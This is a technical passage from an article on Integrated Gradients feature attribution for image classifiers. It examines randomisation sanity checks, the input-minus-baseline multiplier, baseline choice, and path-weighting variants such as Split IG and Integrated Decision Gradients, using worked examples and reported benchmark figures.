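With signs kept, the correlation is zero, because the noise in one map says nothing about the noise in the other. With absolute values, every score at a displaced pixel averages $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, and every other score is exactly 0 in both maps. The covariance is

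$$\text{Cov}(|A|,|B|) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{\pi} - \left(\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{2\pi} \approx 0.159,$$

and the variance of each map is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2\pi} \approx 0.341$. Dividing gives a Pearson correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient, of about 0.47. More generally, if a share $p$ of the pixels is displaced,

$$\text{corr}(|A|,|B|) = \frac{\frac{2}{\pi}(1-p)}{1-\frac{2}{\pi}p}.$$

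The Spearman correlation is higher still, at about 0.86, because all the tied zeros rank below all the other pixels in both maps.

In a window where both maps are zero, SSIM is 1, because only the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ remain in the formula and they cancel. In a window full of unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0, so SSIM is close to 0 as long as $c_2$ is small compared with the variances. If the undisplaced pixels form solid areas, such as the background of a digit, the average SSIM over the image is roughly the share of the image that those areas cover, even if the maps keep their signs.

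| Pixels equal to the baseline | Pearson or Spearman, signs kept | Pearson, absolute | Spearman, absolute | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Half | 0 | 0.47 | 0.86 | about 0.5 |
| 80%, as in MNIST | 0 | 0.58 | 0.98 | about 0.8 |

The first row also applies when the experimenter removes the displacement, because every displacement is then 1. So the measures can give different results for the same pair of maps even when all are calculated correctly. Signed correlation measures whether each pixel's effect has the same direction in both networks. The other measures also reflect where the scores are large, which in this example depends only on the displacement.

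Sundararajan and Taly saw the same pattern on 50 MNIST images. With absolute values and all pixels included, the Spearman correlation between the IG maps of the trained and the randomised network was nearly 1. When they left out the black pixels, it dropped sharply once the output layer was randomised, then levelled off at about 0.4. They got almost the same correlation, 0.424, by multiplying the images by pairs of random vectors. The correlation stays above zero because the remaining pixels differ in brightness, and each pixel's score is multiplied by the same brightness in both maps. When they kept the signs and included all pixels, the correlation fell to zero.

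This is good evidence against the claim that IG ignores the network, though Sundararajan and Taly write that they are not showing IG to be trustworthy. Their 0.424 also partly supports that claim, because when only the size of the scores is considered, the displacement alone accounts for about as much similarity as remains between the trained and the randomised network. Many published heat maps show only the size.

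They suggest drawing positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. In their pictures, the trained network's scores covered whole strokes of a digit, while the randomised networks' scores broke into fragments of alternating sign. The later *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports correlations both with and without absolute values.

### Leaving the multiplier out

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* pointed to multiplying by the input as a likely cause of the result, but did not compare IG with and without it. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the input-minus-baseline multiplier and repeated the tests.

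One study randomised an Inception image classifier layer by layer from the top, with ten random draws per layer, and at each stage computed ordinary IG maps and maps of the average gradient alone, without the input-minus-baseline multiplier. From the third layer on, the average-gradient maps looked random, while the ordinary IG maps still showed the image. SSIM between the original and randomised maps was almost half as high for the average gradient as for ordinary IG. Spearman correlation fell to near zero for both after the first layer and stayed there.

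The noise calculation reproduces most of this. When the gradients are unrelated, removing the displacement lowers SSIM and leaves the signed rank correlation at zero. However, SSIM falls to about 0 in the calculation but only by about half in the experiment, so the displacement can't explain the similarity that remained. Possible sources include edges that enter through the gradient and SSIM's constants, which push the result towards 1 wherever both maps have little contrast.

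"Almost half" therefore describes how one similarity measure responded on very few images, not the displacement's share of the explanation. The main experiment used a single image, with ten draws of random weights per layer. Kokhlikyan and colleagues then averaged over ten images and found similar patterns. Ten images are enough to show that the effect isn't specific to one photo, but too few to estimate its size. The effect should be bigger for a photo with large black areas than for an evenly lit one.

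Some of the apparent randomness in the maps from randomised networks may be numerical integration error. The paper's measure of the gap between the IG scores and the actual change in output averaged 2.8 for the trained network, but reached 12.7 million at one stage of randomisation. Kokhlikyan and colleagues think the randomised networks were less smooth, which made the gradients noisier and the integration less accurate. Replacing ReLUs with softplus, a smooth alternative, lowered the error considerably.

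The label test on MNIST compared a network trained on true labels with one trained on shuffled labels. The digit was visible in both networks' maps with the multiplier, but without it the maps showed almost no trace of the digit and looked random. This was judged by eye, without a similarity measure. Related methods such as DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline, also responded to weight randomisation once the multiplier was removed. The multiplier made much less difference for text.

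### Is a randomised network a fair comparison?

The argument so far assumes that a good map should change completely when the network's weights are randomized. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that whether it should change depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only the digit, so an untrained network can respond only to the strokes. The trained network should respond to them too, so both maps can correctly highlight the same pixels.

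They built tasks where maps from a trained network ought to differ from maps from an untrained one. In one task, they joined two small photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 classifier to name only the object from a certain group of classes. It reached about 77% accuracy. The untrained network's maps highlighted both photos, while the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso. They got similar results with digits that shared the image with a rectangle or a circle. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test, but both it and the plain gradient passed on these tasks.

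Yona and Greenfeld did not test IG, so their results do not rule out the displacement as an explanation for IG's maps. But their paired photos would be a good test. With a black baseline, the espresso and the baboon both have nonzero displacements, so if the baboon faded from the IG map, the average gradient would have to be responsible.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue more broadly against ranking methods by the weight randomisation test. They found that guided backpropagation did badly on that test but clearly outperformed the gradient and IG when they covered parts of the image in order of attribution score and tracked the output. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. They give two reasons for the mismatch.

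The first is that noise passes the test. They prove that, among maps with given patch means and non-negative covariance, SSIM is lowest on average when the covariance is zero. A method that returned a fresh random map every time would achieve this easily. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are noisy, so some of their good performance on the test comes from noise. This directly affects the ablation of the displacement, where the average-gradient map changes more than the IG map when the network is randomised. We would expect that if the average-gradient map depended more visibly on the network, but also if it were simply noisier, and the randomisation test can't separate the two explanations.

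The second reason is that a partly randomised network is still partly the old network. Write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part with its learned weights and $g$ is the upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, $g(\phi(x))$ does not respond to it either. A faithful explanation must therefore give that pixel a low score whether $g$ is learned or random. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above layer 12, a lake surface and a stretch of grass stayed irrelevant, as they should. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomising one layer can leave the outputs largely unchanged. In a ResNet-34, they found a clear correlation between the class scores before and after randomisation.

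These objections are strongest for the early stages of the test. Once every layer is random, the learned lower part $\phi$ is gone too, so it can no longer explain why two maps look alike, but the displacement still can. The objections therefore weaken the case for ranking methods with the test more than they weaken the specific finding about IG. The published version of *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* is also milder than the preprint and warns against overinterpreting the test as a primary criterion.

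*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) proposes two revised versions of the test, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) also presents. Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and checks whether the explanation becomes more complex after the whole network is randomised. This avoids the problem with SSIM, but it may not remove the influence of the displacement. If complexity means how widely the scores spread over the image, a black baseline limits it, because black pixels score zero whatever the weights are.

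The original test is still in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended it from classifiers to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image transformer. In the transformer study, randomising the final layer reduced the rank correlation more steeply than the Pearson correlation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should satisfy. That seems about right, though whether IG satisfies it depends on whether you keep the signs of its scores.

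### Black pixels and shifted inputs

Randomisation aside, the multiplier has a blind spot for pixels that equal the baseline. Suppose a model looks for a bright stroke next to a dark gap, as it might to tell a 3 from an 8:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - x_2).$$

The input is (1, 0), a bright stroke and a dark gap, and the baseline is (0, 0). The average gradient is (1, −0.5), and multiplying it by the input minus the baseline gives IG scores of (1, 0). The gap scores zero, although brightening it would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The average gradient captures this effect with the correct sign, but the multiplier removes it. With a white baseline, the gap would get a nonzero score, but the stroke would score zero.

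The zero is defensible because IG divides up the change in the model's output between the black image and the real one, and $x_2$ is the same in both. But few people have this in mind when they look at a heat map. They assume an unmarked region has no effect on the model's output.

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for the same images with values from −1 to 0. They adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate, so the two networks had the same weights, outputs and gradients. They argue that a reliable explanation should also stay the same. The plain gradient did, but the gradient multiplied by the input changed because the shift altered the multiplier.

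The result for IG depended on the baseline. With the darkest pixel value as the baseline, the maps were identical, because the baseline shifted along with the image and the displacement stayed the same. With a baseline of all zeros, the maps differed, because zero means white in the second encoding. Using zeros for both networks therefore compares IG from a black baseline with IG from a white one. This changes the average gradient as well as the displacement, so deleting the multiplier would remove only part of the difference.

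Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the images by a checkered pattern instead of a constant, again compensating in the biases. The pattern appeared in the IG maps for every baseline they tried. They also used a drawing of a cat to construct a shift that would produce a misleading map of their choosing. Both effects depend on shifting the input without shifting the baseline. If you add the same shift to the baseline, it cancels out of the displacement and the gradients along the path stay the same, so the IG scores don't change. The experiment does show that an analyst who doesn't know how someone preprocessed the data can get a badly wrong map without any warning. A checkerboard is easy to spot in an image, but a similar artefact in audio or tabular data might not be.

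### Sensitivity and contribution

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that multiplying by the input-minus-baseline difference often makes maps sharper, and that some of this sharpness may come from the original image. But they argue that the multiplication has a more fundamental justification, based on the distinction between local attribution, which describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the input, and global attribution, which describes a feature's effect on the output relative to a baseline.

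Their example is a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

Suppose the investor puts €100,000 into the first investment and €1,000 into the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which is the right answer for deciding where to put the next euro. But the first investment accounts for €105,000 of the final capital and the second for only €10,000. These contributions are the gradient entries multiplied by the amounts invested. Both the gradient and the contributions depend on the model, and an investor who confused them could lose money.

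The multiplier is not peculiar to gradient methods either. The simplest way to measure a feature's contribution is to set it to zero and see how much the output falls. Ancona and colleagues show that this difference can also be written as a product,

$$f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = 0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\left(x_{[x_i = \alpha x_i]}\right)d\alpha,$$

where the notation $x_{[x_i = v]}$ means the input with feature $i$ set to $v$. So a method that never computes a gradient still contains the displacement and has the same blind spot. Anyone who rejects the multiplier on principle has to reject measuring contributions by removal too.

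A further reason to keep the multiplier in IG is that the average gradient alone gives neither the gradient at the input nor the feature's contribution. It averages over the whole path from the baseline, so it doesn't describe the model around the input, although Kokhlikyan and colleagues call IG without the multiplier "local". In the earlier example, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the gradient at the input is 0 and the feature's contribution is 1, whether the path runs from 0 to 2 or from 0 to 4. The average gradient is 1/2 over the first path and 1/4 over the second, because the same rise is spread over twice the length. Multiplying by the displacement cancels the effect of the path's length and gives 1 both times.

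The input-minus-baseline multiplier can change how features rank. If a model adds the separate effects of two features, and each raises the output by 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 4), IG gives them equal scores. The average gradient scores the first twice as high as the second, and rescaling the average gradients to the right total would not correct the ranking. The multiplier is therefore needed to measure contributions. For sensitivity to individual pixels at a given image, the gradient at the input is a more direct measure than the average gradient, though it is noisy.

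One therefore shouldn't compare the two versions of IG on a single scale. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes this point about local and global attribution in general. It also defines infidelity, the mean squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict for a perturbation and the actual change. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured an infidelity of 2.84 for IG on the trained Inception network and 0.0001 for the average gradient, where lower is better. These figures measure success at different tasks. For IG the perturbation was the whole step from the input to the baseline, and for the average gradient it was a little random noise, which changes the output far less. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't show that leaving out the displacement is better.

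Max-sensitivity, the measure of stability, was 0.289 with the multiplier and 0.262 without it, averaged over the same ten images. It was also slightly lower without the multiplier at every stage of randomisation. The difference is small, so on this evidence the multiplier is not the main reason IG maps change when the image changes slightly.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the maps with and without the multiplier, which takes little extra computation because both use the same gradients. A bright pixel that stands out only with the multiplier may score high mostly because it is bright. If a pixel stands out only without it, like the dark gap next to the stroke, the model responds to that pixel along the path, but the pixel's value is close to the baseline, so its score in the ordinary IG map is low.

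## Which parts of the path supply the scores?

On a straight path the displacement is the same at every point, so if one stretch contributes more than another of the same length, the difference comes from the gradients. IG weights the gradients at all points equally, whether or not the output is changing there.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) originally argued for IG on the assumption that the parts of the path where the output changes would matter most. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, they brightened thirty ImageNet photos from black to full intensity and recorded the probability that an Inception network gave to the top class. For most photos the curve flattened at around $\alpha = 0.2$, a fifth of the way from baseline to input. In a photo of a reflex camera, the gradients were large early on, when they highlighted the camera, and almost zero later, when they highlighted the area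 above it. Blacking out the areas to the left of the camera and above it raised the probability from 0.994 to 0.997, so the late gradients highlighted irrelevant pixels. They called the early gradients "the primary drivers of the final prediction score".

### Cutting the path in two

Miglani and colleagues tested this assumption by cutting the path at $\alpha^*$, the first point at which the output has covered 90% of its total rise:

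$$\alpha^* = \inf\{\alpha : f(x' + \alpha(x-x')) > f(x') + 0.9\,(f(x)-f(x'))\}.$$

Integrating from 0 to $\alpha^*$ gives an early map, and integrating from $\alpha^*$ to 1 gives a late map. The two maps sum to the ordinary IG map. By completeness, the early scores sum to 90% of the output change and the late scores to 10%. Miglani and colleagues call this division Split IG and suggest using the early map as the explanation.

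They ran it on 2,500 ImageNet images and three classifiers, with a grey baseline, 200 steps and the logit of the labelled class as the output. The table compares map sizes by Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared scores. Cosine similarity is 1 for two maps that differ only in scale and 0 for unrelated ones.

| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position of the cut | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
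| Late norm divided by early norm | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| The same, with the cut at 99% of the rise | 1.57 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Cosine similarity, early and late maps | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity, early and full maps | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, late and full maps | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

On all three networks, the stretch of the path that adds only a tenth of the output change supplies the larger part of the map. The last two rows add no independent evidence for this, because the full map is the sum of the two parts and has to resemble the larger one more. The low similarity between the early and late maps is a separate finding. It matters more to a user, because if the two maps agreed, it would make little difference which one dominated.

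Miglani and colleagues explain the result by the length of the late stretch, which has smaller individual gradients but more of them. This fits Inception-v3, where the late stretch is on average 2.6 times as long as the early one and its norm is 2.5 times as large. It fits VGG-19 less well, because the two stretches are about equally long there but the late norm is still 1.7 times the early one. A minority of images with a very early cut could be raising the average ratio. The norm of a stretch also depends on whether its gradients keep pointing the same way, because gradients that keep changing sign cancel in the sum.

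Another weakness is that the definition of the cut doesn't guarantee a flat output afterward. The cut is the first point where the output passes 90% of its rise, and the output could then overshoot and come back, though the late stretch would still add only 10% on balance. In the example Miglani and colleagues plot, a photo of a harvester, the logit does stay nearly constant after the cut.

### How a flat stretch can dominate the map

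This example has two features and a path of four equal steps. Each entry in the table is the amount that a step adds to a feature's score. The bottom row gives the output increment for each step, which is the sum of the entries above it.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 9 | −3 | 4 | 4 |
| $x_2$ | −3 | 6 | −4 | −3 |
| Output increment | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The output rises by 10, and 9 of this comes in the first two steps. The early map is (6, 3) and the late map is (8, −7). The late scores add up to only 1, but a heat map shows each feature separately, so both large scores remain visible. The full IG map is (14, −4), which gives $x_2$ a negative score even though it helped raise the output in the early steps. The late norm is 1.6 times the early one. The full map has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the late map and 0.74 with the early one, not far from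 the averages for ResNet-50.

This can easily happen in a real network because the output's rate of change along the path is the sum of the features' separate contributions. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this sum has 150,528 terms. The output is flat whenever the terms add up to about zero, and individual terms can still be large. Suppose a network responds to the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels. Brightening both by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged, but one pixel gets a positive score and the other a negative one. Zhuo and Ge describe the same situation geometrically, as the gradient and the path pointing in dissimilar directions in a saturated stretch.

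Miglani and colleagues also summed the absolute scores from each part of the path. On Inception-v3, the late part's sum was 2.5 times the early part's, but the output changed 9 times as much over the early part. Per unit of absolute score, the early part therefore changed the output roughly 23 times as much.

The 2016 paper's results differ partly because it measured gradients of the probability after softmax, whereas Miglani and colleagues used the logit. If $p$ is the probability of the class, softmax multiplies the gradient of that class's logit by $p(1-p)$, leaving aside the terms from other classes. This factor peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. For the reflex camera, with $p = 0.994$, it is about 0.006, so softmax shrinks the late gradients about 40 times more than those where $p$ is 0.5. Using probabilities can thus suppress gradients from the saturated part of the path, but only for confident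 predictions. If the final probability is 0.5, the factor is largest at the input.

The saturated share of the path also varies between models. In the same 2016 paper, a network that screens molecules saturated only over the last tenth of the path, so cutting off the saturated part would remove much less than it does from an image classifier.

### Is the early map a better explanation?

Miglani and colleagues used a variant of the deletion test to compare the maps. They set pixels to the baseline value in steps of 10% of the image, once starting from the highest-ranked pixels and once from the lowest-ranked, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the ranking better separates important pixels from unimportant ones. On Inception-v3, the early map scored 0.284, the full map 0.249 and the late map 0.157. The early map also scored highest on ResNet-50 (0.171 against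 0.146 for the full map) and VGG-19 (0.142 against 0.128).

The early map was also more stable. On VGG-19, max-sensitivity divided by the size of the map was 0.597 for the early map, 0.712 for the full map and 0.896 for the late map. On Inception-v3, the difference between the early and full maps was smaller (0.534 against 0.571).

The deletion test may partly favor the early map, because deleting pixels gradually turns the image into the grey baseline, and the early map's gradients come from images near that baseline. But *Integrated Decision Gradients* also compared the early map with ordinary IG on 5,000 ImageNet images and three other networks, using one deletion test and three insertion tests that start from blurred images, and the early map did better in all twelve comparisons. On ResNet-101, for example, it raised the insertion score from 0.498 to 0.535 and lowered the deletion score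 from 0.181 to 0.148.

The early map is exactly the IG map of the image $x^* = x' + \alpha^*(x - x')$, because the first stretch of the path from $x'$ to $x$ is also the whole path from $x'$ to $x^*$. For a typical photo on Inception-v3, $x^*$ is a washed-out copy with 28% of the original contrast. The logit for this copy has already made 90% of its final rise, so the copy is a reasonable stand-in for the photo, but the map misses any detail that the network detects only at higher contrast. The late map is the IG map of the full photo with the washed-out copy as its baseline. A user who wants to know why the logit is high therefore needs mainly the early map, while the late map shows what full contrast adds to the logit.

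Miglani and colleagues suggest plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path and, if a long flat stretch contributes a lot, comparing the ordinary map with the early map. They don't recommend discarding the late part of the path by default.

### Weighting by how fast the output changes

A cut at 90% is arbitrary, and it keeps any flat stretch that comes before it. Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG) replaces the cut with a weight, the rate at which the output is changing at each point:

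$$\text{IDG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(\alpha))\;\frac{d f(\gamma(\alpha))}{d\alpha}\;d\alpha.$$

On parts of the path where the output is flat, the weight is zero, so the gradients there add nothing to the scores, however large they are. This weight comes from the model rather than the analyst, and it differs from image to image.

In the four-step example, each step covers a quarter of the path, so the weights are 24, 12, 0 and 4, four times the output increments. The IDG scores are (196, −12), compared with (14, −4) for IG. Under IDG, $x_2$ loses most of its importance relative to $x_1$ because the large negative entry in step 3 has a weight of 0.

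These scores add up to 184, while the output rose by 10. *Integrated Decision Gradients* claims that the method keeps completeness and linearity as long as the output never falls along the path, but the formula contradicts this. Adding the scores over all features gives

$$\sum_i \text{IDG}_i(x) = \int_0^1\left(\frac{d f(\gamma(\alpha))}{d\alpha}\right)^2 d\alpha,$$

which in general is not the change in output. Doubling the model's output also quadruples every score, so linearity fails. Neither problem affects the ranking of features within one image, but the scores are no longer in the units of the output, and one can't compare their sizes between images. In addition, where the output falls, the weight is negative and reverses the sign of every contribution.

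A method can exclude flat stretches of the path, where the output doesn't change, and still satisfy completeness. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* divides each step's change in output among the features, so a flat step adds nothing to their scores.

The output often rises within a small part of the path, which evenly spaced steps may barely sample. IDG therefore first computes the output at 50 evenly spaced points, then places 50 gradient computations where the output grew most. In one example, 31 of the 50 fell in the first fifth of the path, where the logit rose from 0 to 7.2. Without this adaptive sampling, the same image needed about 600 steps for a map of similar quality. In a check on ten images, deletion scores were poor when the first pass used only a few points and much better when it used 20.

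Weighting and sampling are separate changes, and the paper's appendix reports results for every combination of them on ResNet-101. The appendix's IG scores differ slightly from those in the main comparison.

| | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, even steps | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| IG, adaptive steps | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| IDG, even steps | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| IDG, adaptive steps | 0.586 | 0.110 |

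The weighting alone improves insertion by 0.033 and deletion by 0.032. Adaptive sampling alone improves them by 0.019 and 0.021, more than half as much, although the paper calls its effect on IG minor. Together they improve insertion by 0.073, more than the sum of the separate gains. This would be expected if the weighting depends on having enough samples where the output rises.

The second row is hard to interpret because unevenly spaced steps can weight the path by accident. If the program corrected for the length of each step, the gain can only come from a change in numerical error. If it averaged the gradients without that correction, the extra samples in the steep stretch weight the path by the output's rate of change, as IDG does. The paper's remark that IG still weights all gradients equally here suggests an uncorrected average. In that case, the second and third rows approximate the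 same scores, up to scale.

In the main experiment, the early map, which cuts the path at 90%, improved ResNet-101's insertion score by 0.037 and its deletion score by 0.033, about as much as IDG's weighting does with even steps. The two experiments may not have used the same images, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign here that IDG's smooth weighting works better than the cut. Much of IDG's lead in the main experiment, where it scored 0.592 on insertion and 0.108 on deletion, seems to depend on its adaptive sampling.

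*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, a paper by other researchers, tests IDG on 1,000 images. With pixels ranked by absolute score, IDG had a DiffID of 0.177 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.080 for IG. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, IDG had 0.280 and IG had 0.164. On ResNet-50, 61% of IDG's positive scores were inside the object's outline, compared with 52% of IG's.

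IDG and IG performed about the same on sensitivity-n, which removes random groups of pixels and correlates the sum of their signed scores with the resulting change in the output. The correlations on ResNet-50 were 0.021 for IDG and 0.020 for IG, each with a margin of error of 0.004. Emphasising the steep part of the path improved the ranking of pixels but did not make the signed scores better at predicting the effect of removing a group of pixels.

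### Weighting towards the input

Kamalov and colleagues emphasised the opposite end of the path, the input end, with the weight $e^{\alpha}$ in their dementia study. They argue that an analyst can stress the input end to see what completes a prediction, or the baseline end to see how the prediction starts to form. The study tested only the input end and didn't compare the results with ordinary IG. It also doesn't show the network's output along the path, so readers can't tell whether the weight favoured a saturated stretch.

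Path-Sampled IG, the baseline averaging of Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, also gives most weight to the input end of the path, which Miglani and colleagues propose to cut off. Each map in the average is a late map in Split IG's terms, with the cut at its baseline. The weight at any point is the probability of drawing a baseline before it. This probability can stay level or rise along the path but never fall, so no sampling distribution can give the early stretch more weight than the late one.

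Suppose a network's output makes 90% of its rise at a steady rate by $\alpha = 0.28$ and the remaining 10% at a slower steady rate after that, roughly as on Inception-v3. If baselines are sampled uniformly along the path, the weight $\alpha$ averages 0.14 over the early stretch and 0.64 over the late one. If scores build up evenly within each stretch, this weighting raises the norm of the late stretch's scores from 2.5 times that of the early stretch's to about 11 times. The scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output at the baselines. This total is 19% of the full output change, because most of the baselines lie on the late stretch, where the output is close to its final value.

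This also weakens the method's main claimed advantage, its lower variance. The noise's standard deviation falls only to 58%, so if the total of the scores falls to 19%, the noise is about three times as large relative to that total. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues did not test the method on a trained network. The equivalence does save computation, because one weighted sum, which takes as much computation as ordinary IG, replaces a separate run for each random baseline. For smooth functions, the sum's error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ with $m$ steps, instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$ with $m$ random baselines.

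A better argument for staying near the input is that the rest of the path can cross regions where the model behaves differently. In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) use a two-region function much like the one that isolated the baseline's effect on the gradients. Around the input (1.5, 1.5) it equals $3x_1 + x_2$, so $x_1$ has three times the effect of $x_2$. But the first two-thirds of the path from (0, 0) lie in a region where it equals $x_1 + 3x_2$, so IG returns (2.5, 3.5), which ranks $x_2$ higher. They call this counter-intuitive. They propose drawing baselines from training images for which the model gives similar outputs, so that the path is more likely to stay in the input's region.

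Whether IG is wrong here depends on what the analyst wants to know. The output rises by 6 between (0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5), and $x_2$ did contribute 3.5 of that. An analyst who wants to know how a slight change to the input would affect the output has reason to discount the first region, but a path from a distant baseline is an odd choice for that question anyway. Yang and colleagues report better results than existing path methods on ImageNet, but their method changes the baselines as well as the region, so those results don't isolate the effect of changing the region.

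Three papers, covering at least seven image classifiers, report that giving more weight to the part of the path where the output rises improves the ranking of pixels. Nobody has shown a comparable gain from simply weighting IG towards the input. The output rises early on the path for these classifiers and baselines, but an early position is not useful in itself. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that in language models, attribution from the part of the path near an all-zero baseline concentrates on the first few tokens of the text, and that this distortion dominates the IG scores.

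### Where does IG gather its scores?

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* also reports accumulation curves, which seem to contradict Miglani and colleagues. For 100 images, the paper measured how much absolute attribution each step of the path added, as a share of the total over all steps. IG accumulated most of its attribution early, and IDG accumulated even more of its attribution early, with a sharp spike at the start. A method that averages over many baselines from the training data accumulated attribution almost evenly.

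The two experiments measure different quantities. Split IG adds up each feature's contributions over a whole stretch and then takes the size of the result. An accumulation curve takes absolute values at every step and adds them afterwards. If a feature gains 9 in one step and loses 3 in the next, Split IG counts 6 and the accumulation curve counts 12. The four-step example shows how far apart the answers can be:

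| Measure | Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 3 and 4 | Late share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum of the scores | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Absolute values taken after adding up each stretch (Split IG) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Absolute values taken at every step (accumulation curve) | 21 | 15 | 42% |

Contributions from the early part of the path have a larger total magnitude, but much of it cancels within each feature. The late contributions are smaller but keep their sign, so more of them remains in the final map. Real networks may well behave this way, since the gradient is more likely to change direction while the output is changing quickly. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) traces some of the noise in IG maps to large, correlated gradients on irrelevant pixels along the straight-line path, which would also remain in the map because they don't cancel.

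A third kind of curve plots the signed sum in the first row. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the running total of IG scores for Inception V4 and finds that it rises quickly and then levels off. By completeness, this curve must match the model's output along the path, apart from numerical error. It therefore shows where the output changes, but it cannot reveal whether a late part of the path contributes many scores that cancel each other out.

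The papers may also disagree partly because they define "early" differently. On ResNet-50, Miglani and colleagues cut the path at 0.38 on average. If 60% of IG's absolute attribution came evenly from the first half of the path, only 46% would come before that cut, and the late part would be larger on either measure. The two papers also used different numbers of steps and different images. Neither computed both measures on the same images, though this would take no extra gradients.

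The Split IG measure is the relevant one for reading a heat map, because the map shows each feature's net contribution over the whole path. The accumulation curve is better for seeing where along the path the gradients are most active, including activity that does not appear in the map.

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* proposes Reveal-IG, which gathers most of its attribution late in the path and still does well. Each point on its path is a cloud of noisy images rather than a single image. The clouds narrow around the input, and the method attributes the model's average output over each one. On ResNet-50, DiffID was 0.196 when the last cloud kept a moderate spread, but dropped to 0.104 when that cloud shrank almost to the clean image, not far above ordinary IG's 0.080. This comparison does not isolate the last stretch of the path, because the final spread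 also affects the earlier clouds. But it suggests that late gradients are a problem mainly when they come from single sharp images, where they are noisy, and that averaging out the noise can be an alternative to cutting the path short.

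## What does the model's gradient contribute?

With a fixed baseline and a straight path, the gradient is the only factor in an IG score that depends on the model. Replacing it with 1 or with random numbers, as in the earlier examples, removes the gradient's size, its sign and the differences between features all at once. Two newer methods alter the gradient more selectively. Their changes are easier to see when the attribution formula is written in a different form.

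### Sharing out the change in output

Cut the path into small steps and write $\delta f_k$ for the output increment over step $k$. In IG, each feature earns its gradient times its own movement during the step, and these amounts add up to $\delta f_k$ if the step is small. IG therefore shares each increment among the features:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f_k, \qquad w_i = \frac{g_i d_i}{\sum_j g_j d_j},$$

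where $g_i$ is the gradient at that step and $d_i$ the displacement of feature $i$. The length of the step cancels out of the weights.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* uses this form to compare methods, but describes IG as approximately having weights proportional to $g_i$ alone. This is accurate only if every feature has the same displacement. The running example, $f = x_1x_2$ with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0), shows the difference:

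| Weights proportional to | Share of each increment | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × displacement (IG) | 1/2, 1/2 | (1, 1) |
| Gradient | 1/3, 2/3 | (0.67, 1.33) |
| Squared gradient | 1/5, 4/5 | (0.4, 1.6) |
| Nothing (equal shares) | 1/2, 1/2 | (1, 1) |

Equal shares match IG here by coincidence. If the input had a third feature that the model ignores, IG would give the three features scores of 1, 1 and 0, while equal shares would give each 0.67.

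Every row adds up to 2. This form always satisfies completeness, because the weights sum to 1 and the increments add up to the total change in output. Even random weights would satisfy it if they summed to 1. A program that uses measured increments also gets the right total with any number of steps, so the usual check that the scores add up can't detect when it used too few.

IG's weights can be negative or very large. In a flat step, where the output doesn't change, one feature may gain 4 while another loses 4, and no finite weights can produce those amounts from an increment of zero. If a method restricts its weights to between 0 and 1, a flat step adds nothing to any feature's score. Gradients can stay large after the output has levelled off, as Kapishnikov and colleagues also found, so restricting the weights changes how much each stretch of the path counts as well as how the features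 share each increment.

### Squared gradients

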